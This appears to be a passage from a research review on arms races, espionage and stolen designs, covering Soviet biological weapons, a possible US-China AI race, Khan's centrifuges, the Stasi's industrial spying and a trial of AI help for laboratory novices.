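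Wellerstein's notes on a talk by Leitenberg describe an American operation to mislead Moscow about biological weapons. Soviet observers had watched an American test of a biological agent near Johnston Island in the Pacific in the 1960s. The Army and the FBI used a double agent to persuade Moscow that the test had involved a different biological agent and that the United States was continuing a vigorous biological programme. In the early 1970s, with a treaty under negotiation, officials realised this was a bad idea and cancelled the operation, but they had no believable way to take the story back. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans, apparently passed on similar claims. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been too clever.

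Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it "may" have caused a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, which later escaped from a plant at Sverdlovsk. The timing fits their view, since Soviet leaders stepped up the biological work in January 1973, at about the time false reports were reaching them.

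However, they had decided on the new programme between 1969 and 1971, and Zilinskas describes people who wanted it for other reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. According to former colleagues, he said that the party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was defending it against officers who thought the country's many nuclear weapons made it useless. Both men could make a stronger case if the Americans were cheating.

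Soviet officers could also misread American intentions without a double agent misleading them. In 1970 an American military journal printed a speculative article about "ethnic weapons", which would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would usually have meant official approval, and Soviet officers probably read it that way. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, which was real at that time.

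The decisive documents are still secret, and the scientists who gave interviews were too junior to know why the leadership acted. Senior KGB officials probably had enough raw intelligence to see that the Americans had stopped, but they may not have passed it on. The leaders may have been misled by their own officials, or they may have known the truth and used the claim that the American programme continued as an excuse. The American deception most likely did not start the new Soviet programme, but it may have enlarged the anthrax work, and it gave Smirnov's opponents one more argument to answer.

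### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American politicians and executives often talk of a race with China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a new Manhattan Project to build human-level general AI first. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence before the United States, at least in its public statements and behavior. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

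They suspect that the story comes mainly from the American side, especially from technology companies that lobby against regulation. Like the Air Force in 1961, those companies know more than the public does and gain if the threat looks large. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

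There is evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. The month before, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had called it the ultimate goal of his company's AI work. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret state-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The team included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of these machines, and some of them worked under false names, a level of secrecy much closer to that of the Manhattan Project.

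Neither report shows that the Chinese government has decided to race. Alibaba is a company, and its American competitors have similar ambitions. A country that can't buy the best chip-making machines has good reason to build its own, whether it wants the chips for superintelligence, phones or missiles. On the public evidence, some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence, while the state is trying to stop depending on foreign chips. But the lack of an announced state programme is only weak evidence that none exists. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then developed them in secret for some twenty years.

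Better spying settled the question for missiles, but it might not for AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show what the computers inside are doing. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds that the difficulty depends on the country as well as the technology. The more control a government has over private firms, and the more closely its civilian and military industries work together, the less an outsider can tell from a company's peaceful products.

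Kot argues that this is partly why American policy hardened. For years the United States tried to sell China technology for civilian use while keeping it from the Chinese military. As civilian and military uses became harder to separate, it moved towards restricting the whole country's access, most sharply with the chip controls of October 2022. Even if China was not racing, such measures could give it a reason to start. Rendall and colleagues fear that portraying the two countries as racing could have the same effect.

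### When spying calms a race

Discovering that a rival has a weapon is usually easier than being sure that it doesn't. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is racing. If its spies would notice a real race 60% of the time, and they find nothing, the chance falls only to 29%. If they would notice it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. The Corona satellites moved the United States from roughly the first case to the second. The Allies had hardly looked inside Germany, so for most of the war they could infer very little from the lack of alarming news.

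Reassuring news also has to arrive early, before a project has spent most of its money or found another enemy to justify it.

Accurate spying can feed a race, as it did in Moscow in 1942. False reports have an extra danger, because the side that planted them can't easily withdraw them. Khrushchev's boasts and the American deception were both meant to gain an advantage over the enemy, but may have encouraged it to build more weapons. In each case, people inside the deceived government also stood to gain from believing the story.

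These three cases can't show how often fears of a race are false, because they are famous partly for the fears being wrong and the consequences serious. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and in the 1970s they had little good intelligence on the largest biological weapons programme in history. Cases where spying worked best may be missing, because a government that learns in time that its rival isn't racing may never start a race for historians to study. To find out how common false alarms are, researchers would have to list every suspected race, including those that came to nothing, and check what each rival was really doing.

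## Case histories and interviews: why stolen designs are hard to use

A spy can deliver a rival's designs as well as news of its progress, but the recipients still have to make the designs work. How long that takes depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that documents do not convey. Researchers have studied this knowledge by interviewing weapons scientists and tracing what happened to particular designs after others copied them. If it matters as much as many of these researchers think, theft helps a trailing competitor catch up less than the number of stolen documents suggests.

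### What weapons scientists told interviewers

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons, which reappears as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), rests partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including bomb designers and computing specialists. By the late 1980s designers worked with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they thought a newcomer would need more than the programs. They said that even the best programs left out "major pieces of physics", and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosion was pretty good. Designers had to judge which parts of a program to trust, a skill they had learned over years of comparing predictions with nuclear tests.

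One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up. A new recruit with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States ranged from about fifty to seventy. Manufacturing also depended on skill. For one step, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as a worker's eye.

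These people had reasons to stress their own judgement. Some of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they could argue that more tests were needed to develop that judgement. They also worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error, whereas a first bomb can be larger and tolerate more error. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both points, so they also look at how newcomers fared.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. Its staff could read documents from Los Alamos, the first laboratory, but few had ever designed a bomb, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, one so feebly that its tower was still standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. However, it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are weak evidence that copying is hard.

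Foreign programmes had even less contact with American designers, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument, but reply that the newcomers succeeded by re-creating the skill for themselves. Even the Soviet and British teams, which set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, had to reinvent much of it. Later programmes also benefit from knowing that a bomb can be built, and they can hire engineers from civilian nuclear power.

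Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, says in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main barrier to making biological weapons turned out to be knowledge, not access to technology. She and a colleague interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, from technicians and biologists to managers and administrative staff. Biological weapons look easier to copy because living agents multiply and many universities teach the basic techniques, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) adds in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail. Much depends on whether managers let people learn from one another, which is difficult when a secret programme compartmentalises its work, whether it is using stolen technology or guarding its own.

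*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examines the former Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, to find out what a hostile state or terrorist group could gain by hiring its staff. Ken Alibek ran the plant from 1983. By his account, specialists from Sverdlovsk came to help, but the weapon was not ready for testing until 1987. His workers also had to finish and equip the buildings, so missing skill explains only part of the delay.

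Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, found a similar problem in open research. In 2002 a laboratory at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had made poliovirus from the published genetic sequence. When Vogel interviewed the scientists, she learned that the work depended on a cell extract that few laboratories could prepare reliably, even with written instructions.

A group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill than the people in these studies had. A lack of skill is not entirely reassuring either, because stealing documents without gaining the practice to use them is close to the worst kind of theft in the race model by Stafford and colleagues.

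### Copying a bomber, and copying everything

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the bombers. Stalin then told the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead of finishing a comparable bomber of his own. Tupolev's engineers could take a complete aircraft apart and measure it, which was better than working from stolen drawings.

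About 900 factories and institutes took part, producing 105,000 drawings, mostly in the first year. The factories then had to make the parts, but American aluminium sheet came in thicknesses that Soviet mills did not produce. Slightly thicker sheet would have added weight and thinner sheet would have weakened the aircraft, so engineers had to recalculate the parts. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes severe problems with components from the landing gear to the engines. The engines were a Soviet design, with cylinders similar to those of an American engine that Soviet factories had already built under licence.

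The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* reports that it took two years to produce a flyable aircraft and that more than 270 were in service by 1950. Copying clearly succeeded here, but the Soviet Union already had experienced designers and a large aircraft industry, and it had paid for some of the relevant American knowledge before the war. Its engineers could also compare each part with the original and fly the finished aircraft repeatedly, whereas bomb designers get few tests, and each test destroys the bomb.

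Copying also left the Soviet Union with an ageing aircraft. The B-29 first flew in 1942, and in the Korean War Soviet-built jet fighters shot down enough B-29s that the Americans stopped using them by day.

The KGB later made copying routine. Its Directorate T collected Western science and technology through officers abroad, known as Line X. They worked from lists of what Soviet ministries and factories wanted. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer whom the French called Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents. The documents revealed the lists, the names of many Line X officers and much of what they had obtained.

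Computers were among the main targets, but copying them helped the Soviet Union less than copying the B-29 had. Engineers in the Soviet bloc based their Ryad computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Ryads appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next series. A manual or a sample machine could show the engineers what to build, but they still had to learn to make reliable chips and disk drives in large numbers. By the time they had learned, IBM had moved on to newer designs, so theft could keep Soviet industry informed but could not help it catch up.

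The Farewell documents also made stolen technology less trustworthy. Gus Weiss, an American official who worked on the response, later wrote that the CIA had arranged for faulty chips, turbines and plans to reach Soviet buyers. A more famous story, that doctored software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, comes mainly from another former official's memoir, and others dispute it. Even a few faulty items could create a lot of work, because a buyer who suspects sabotage has to check everything, as Beria did with the stolen papers on the atomic bomb.

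### Khan's centrifuges

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan offered his services to Pakistan. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge plans. Obtaining fissile material is the main obstacle to building a bomb, so the plans seemed to be what Pakistan needed.

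Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks the stolen centrifuge plans hindered Pakistan more than they helped. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. It also could not make many of the parts, so Khan had to set up a network of foreign suppliers.

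Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design. Countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own needed two years on average. The comparison is a little unfair to Khan, because some of the extra four years went into a machine that enriches more uranium than a simple centrifuge does. But Pakistan was in a hurry, and it might well have had enriched uranium sooner by building more of the simple ones.

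The three countries that later bought from Khan fared very differently.

| Buyer | What it did with them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Made little progress, with few trained staff and perhaps no firm wish for a bomb | Gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant |
| Iran | Built the inferior early model, then worked on machines based on Pakistan's better P-2 | Began enriching uranium in 2006 with 164 linked centrifuges |
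| North Korea | Chose the P-2 and learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009 | Enlarged its stockpile, though its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium |

Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". North Korea did best because it picked the better design and quickly stopped depending on foreign parts.

The sales also exposed the buyers. All the programmes used similar parts, so intelligence agencies that recognised one country's orders could look for the same orders elsewhere. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted it on the ship BBC China. Knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

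Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. This is convincing for Libya but seems too generous for Iran, whose program shows that a government can build an industry from a bad design if it keeps working on it for decades. Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 and took almost twenty years to start enriching in earnest. But according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, the early model had made most of Iran's low-enriched uranium by 2021, and nearly 7,000 of these machines were running in November 2022.

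Racing contributed to both the theft and the sales. Pakistan wanted to answer India quickly and took what looked like a shortcut. It also let its plutonium and uranium programmes compete with each other and barely supervised Khan, which left him free to do business abroad.

### Engineers who changed countries

The centrifuge had reached Urenco partly through another man who moved between countries. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, which had taken him prisoner at the end of the Second World War. After his release, he rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia. A British research director learned about this work there and revived British interest in centrifuges, which eventually led to Urenco. After Zippe finished a detailed report in 1960, the American government decided to classify centrifuge research and told him that, as a foreigner,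 he could no longer work on it. He then took his experience back to his German employer.

The United States lost a more important engineer through its fear of spies. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military, which sent him to Germany in 1945 to question rocket engineers. In June 1950, a few months after Klaus Fuchs confessed, officials withdrew Qian's security clearance because they believed he had been a communist, which he denied. He then tried to leave for China. The government held him until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated, and then deported him.

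Within about a year Qian was running China's new missile research institute. Most of his recruits had never worked on a rocket, and he began by giving them introductory lectures. In November 1960 China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of the Soviet R-2. In 1964 it successfully tested a longer-range missile of its own, and two years later it fired one with a live nuclear warhead.

Qian doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Soviet Union had provided missiles, drawings and advisers, and other Chinese engineers had also trained abroad. But the Soviet advisers left in the summer of 1960, and the Chinese launched their copy only a few months later, so by then they could evidently use the drawings without help. The American government, trying to keep rocket technology from communists, had detained Qian, one of its leading rocket scientists, for five years and then sent him to communist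 China. His experience in training engineers and organising a large project was still useful after the detention, and it probably helped the Chinese work without the advisers.

### Old centrifuges and new fighters

Many countries may no longer have needed a supplier by the time Khan was selling centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest resources (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Australia's programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Secret American and British studies had also concluded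 that many states could build centrifuges.

The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Zippe's report was also available to anyone who could find a copy, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he had obtained one. Building a centrifuge still takes tacit knowledge, but much of it is now the general skill of good machinists and engineers, which a country can acquire without help from a centrifuge designer.

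Kemp thinks the main remaining difficulty is managing a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons. Poor management would explain why Libya got so little from Khan's parts. Countries that lack the ability to develop a technology are more likely to buy it and less able to use it. A study that simply compared buyers with countries that worked alone could therefore make foreign help look more harmful than it is.

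Most countries that could have gone on from centrifuges to a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, did not. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. He would keep some export controls, because they still hinder the spread of more advanced centrifuges and can hold back a badly run programme. Most of the 14 countries he studied did not have to protect their work from sabotage, so a state with powerful enemies may find the same centrifuge harder to build.

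*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced conventional weapons have become harder to copy. Scholars had generally assumed that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research, as Imperial Germany did when it produced a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* within about three years. China's J-20 fighter, by contrast, entered service about twelve years after the American F-22. Interviewed in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the two say that modern weapons are so complex that countries now gain far less from industrial espionage and reverse engineering. A fighter's engines, sensors and software all have to work together, and no single engineer knows, or file contains, everything needed to make them do so.

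The comparison is imperfect because Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while China in the 1990s was not. Some of China's longer delay may therefore reflect its weaker industrial base rather than the complexity of the weapon. China has also made rapid progress since 2019. It has built the J-20 in large numbers, and two new, more advanced Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. Still, this progress fits the view that China had to build up its own skill and could not simply steal it.

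Kemp and the Gillis can both be right, because a country that wants a basic centrifuge is copying a design that has not changed in sixty years, while a country that wants the best fighter must catch up with rivals who keep improving theirs. In a race at the frontier, theft may therefore close less of the gap than it does in the models, which treat it as a simple fall in Δ. But an old technology can become easier to copy while remaining just as dangerous, so more countries become able to use it even if none of them catches the leader.

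### Can AI supply the missing skill?

In case histories, the effect of skill is hard to separate from the effects of money, materials and motivation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

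The participants had five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and is commonly used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. But 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

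So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit for beginners is therefore unlikely, but AI could still more than double their success rate or slightly reduce it.

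The details only partly support the argument about tacit knowledge. Biologists usually learn to grow cells from an experienced colleague, yet more than half of the internet group learned without one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, which suggests that watching the work on video can replace some personal teaching. In the DNA task, the AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors in explicit knowledge rather than manual skill, so better models could fix them.

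Participants may also have used the AI badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, but those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. A trained biologist would have been more likely to notice wrong answers and ask better questions. The copiers in most of the historical cases were teams of professionals, so a trial with beginners cannot show how much AI would help a state that had stolen a design.

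The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the steps separately. They also gave participants models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. But participants started with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released much more capable models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

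## Statistical studies: industrial spying, nuclear assistance and who acquires weapons

Case histories can show how hard one stolen design was to use, but historians tend to pick striking cases. Economists and political scientists have compared many industries, companies and countries to find out what theft and assistance usually achieve. They need records of who received what, which thieves rarely leave, although East Germany did.

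### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched these records to the productivity of East and West German industries from 1970 to 1989. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with each item's date, source and keywords. The median informant sent four items, while one source at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industries. About two-thirds of these items concerned office machines, computers and electronics.

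The researchers measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their East German figures come from internal statistical records, which officials had less reason to manipulate than the published ones. A 2017 draft of the study sets out the method. Slightly simplified, the equation for each industry is

change in ln(A_W/A_E) = b·(S/Y) + c·P − d·ln(A_W/A_E) + industry effect + period effect + error

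A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity, so the left side is the change in the gap over the next three years. S is the number of items the Stasi received about the industry in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's output in East Germany. P is the difference between the two countries in patent applications per unit of output, a rough measure of ordinary research. The term with d allows for backward industries tending to catch up faster. The last two effects control for permanent differences between industries and for anything that affected all industries at once. If b is negative, more spying was followed by a narrower gap.

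An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information from spying narrowed the productivity gap between West and East Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a commentary by an American think tank. Without spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, as the draft calculates, it would have been about 30% as productive without spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch testified that its operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutschmarks a year. Salaries and the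 work of turning information into products would add to the cost, but spying evidently cost little compared with what it brought in.

The main difficulty is reverse causation, since the gap may have affected the spying. When West German engineers invented more, the gap widened and there was more to steal, which would make spying look less useful than it was. The Stasi may also have concentrated on industries it expected to fall behind or catch up.

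Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information that had nothing to do with the Stasi's plans for an industry. One source was the informants already at work in 1970. They could rarely move to another industry, so what they sent later depended mostly on careers they had chosen long before. Another was the departure of productive informants, many of whom probably stopped because they retired or lost their jobs. In the draft, the estimate of b was −0.049 in the ordinary regression, −0.066 using the old informants and −0.121 using the departures. The differences could be due to chance, but they are no reason to think that the ordinary regression overstates the effect. The estimate from departures would be too large if West German counterintelligence had been most active in the fastest-moving industries, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

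They also repeated the analysis for 18 other developed economies, with which East Germany did not share its stolen information. None of them significantly closed its gap with West Germany when the Stasi received more information. A coincidental change in West German growth would probably have shown up in these comparisons too.

### A few good items, in industries that could use them

Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been of little use. Its evaluators graded items from 1980 onwards and gave only 2.8% of them the top mark, "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. The details are less certain, because their draft gives ungraded items the average grade of the informant who sent them, and items with low grades also seem to have helped. But the general result fits the history of Soviet atomic spying.

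Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the draft, a given flow of information narrowed the gap six times as much in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest as in the third quarter, and had no clear effect in the quarter where it was furthest behind. Engineers who nearly understand a technology can probably make better use of a stolen document about it. So theft may narrow gaps most when they are already small, which is when the risk of disaster is highest in the model with perfect decisiveness.

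East Germany fell further behind in computers and electronics even though they were the Stasi's main target. According to the draft, West German industry was 4.8 times as productive as East German industry in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Without spying, the 1989 gap would have been 6.6 times. The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers had much the same problem.

East Germany's own research suffered. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, compared with an East German average of 0.31. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the programme as a whole failed because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying crowded out research but still consider the programme a success. In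 the draft's simulation, if the spying had never happened, extra East German research would have made up only about a quarter of the productivity lost without it. The greater harm may have come after reunification in 1990, when East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with firms that had decades more practice in research, but the study does not settle this.

East Germany was an unusual case because Western embargoes kept it from buying much of what it stole, and it shared a language with its main target. A country that can license technology or hire foreign engineers would probably gain less from spying.

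### What theft does to the victim

The Stasi's spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because companies in the two countries hardly competed with each other. People who cite the study sometimes overlook this. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report that estimated the European Union's losses from cyber theft at up to €60 billion in economic growth. That report relied heavily on the 2017 draft of the Stasi study, which measured East Germany's gains from spying in a case where researchers detected no loss to West Germany.

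*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) measures the losses from 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. China benefited in 80% of them. Comparing the victims before and after the theft, the study finds that revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years.

Companies targeted in failed thefts did not decline, as they should have if thieves tended to choose companies that were already about to decline. In one failed theft, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its secrets before leaving for a job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

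If the leader spends less on research after a theft, the gap can narrow because the leader slows down as well as because the follower advances. But the gains to the thieves are hard to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports first fell and then recovered, with no net gain. The lack of a Chinese gain is consistent with the case histories of stolen designs. It is also a reason to doubt the size of the American loss, since other sellers would normally take over the lost sales. Something else may have been hurting these industries at the same time.

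Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that the victim companies became more secretive, though they had expected this. The companies did not patent less with foreign inventors, and other inventors cited their patents as often as before. For these companies, at least, theft did not lead to the kind of secrecy that replaced open publication in physics after 1939.

The study includes only thefts that were discovered and made public. A company is more likely to notice a theft when a rival starts to take its customers, so the known cases are probably worse than average, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Some companies in the comparison group may also have lost secrets without knowing it, which would make the effect look smaller, and nobody knows which error is larger. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 report by the security firm McAfee, whose author believed that most victims never find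 out about the theft.

### Why some countries get the bomb

Political scientists have used similar methods to study which countries acquire nuclear weapons. Some of their theories concern demand, or why a government would want the bomb. In a well-known 1996 article, Scott Sagan gave three reasons. A government may want to deter an enemy, domestic groups such as the nuclear establishment may push for weapons that bring them money and influence, or leaders may see the bomb as a mark of a great power. Norms can also discourage a government from getting the bomb, when having it makes a country an outcast. Sagan thought each reason mattered in some cases and none was dominant.

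Supply theories start from the fact that a country needs the ability to build a bomb as well as the desire for one. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, argues that help from a more advanced state can provide a proven design, pass on tacit knowledge and save money. It can also get a country close to a bomb before others have time to stop it. He counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with the weapon itself or with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, or the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that even peaceful help, such as training scientists or supplying reactors, makes countries more likely to seek and obtain weapons.

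Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines what it takes to adopt military innovations in general. One requirement is money, which is less of an obstacle when the technology also has commercial uses. The other is organisational change, because armed forces may have to retrain their people and give up methods they are good at. Expensive innovations reach few states, while those that require a great deal of reorganisation spread slowly and can favour newcomers with no established methods to give up. Aircraft carriers require both heavy spending and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but changes how an armed group works, and older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it. In this theory, whoever steals a design still needs the money and an organisation that can change.

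### Does help from abroad lead to a bomb?

Kroenig tested his theory on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period. Twelve countries received sensitive nuclear assistance, and three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the roughly 140 others. North Korea, another of the twelve, tested its first bomb in 2006.

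He then used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes a country's chance of acquiring weapons in a given year if it has not yet done so. The ranges below are calculated from his coefficients and standard errors.

| Factor | Multiplies the yearly chance by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Industrial capacity (steelmaking and a large electricity supply) | 31 | 14 to 66 |
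| A long-standing rivalry with another state | 11 | 0.7 to 158 |
| An alliance with a nuclear power | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 |

Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, nuclear assistance multiplied the chance of acquiring weapons by 4.4, so it seems to help countries that are already trying. Kroenig also matched recipients with similar countries that had received no help and found an even larger effect.

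These results depend on three countries. Kroenig reports that the effect remains if he removes any one of them, but is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two. His fullest model also has nine explanatory variables for at most nine acquisitions, while a common rule of thumb is about ten events per variable. With so few cases, the figure of eight times could easily be far too high or too low. The direction of the effect is believable, because the histories show how the help worked. France built Israel's reactor and plutonium plant and trained its scientists. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully running. Israel and Pakistan got experienced people along with the equipment, whereas Libya mostly lacked such people when it bought from Khan.

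The evidence on civilian help is more divided. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. But when Kroenig added foreign help with building reactors to his model, recipients were less likely to get the bomb, significantly so in some versions. He suggests that countries may have given up the option of nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended.

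Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with a power reactor working or under construction were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued a bomb. Since 1954, only five countries have started a weapons programme after an energy programme, and only Argentina had a reactor running by the time its weapons programme began.

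Miller accepts that an energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit, so outsiders are more likely to notice secret work. Most countries with power reactors also import their fuel, so suppliers can punish them. A country that wants to avoid attention may do better without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be able to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead worked secretly on enriching uranium and was probably within a few years of a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

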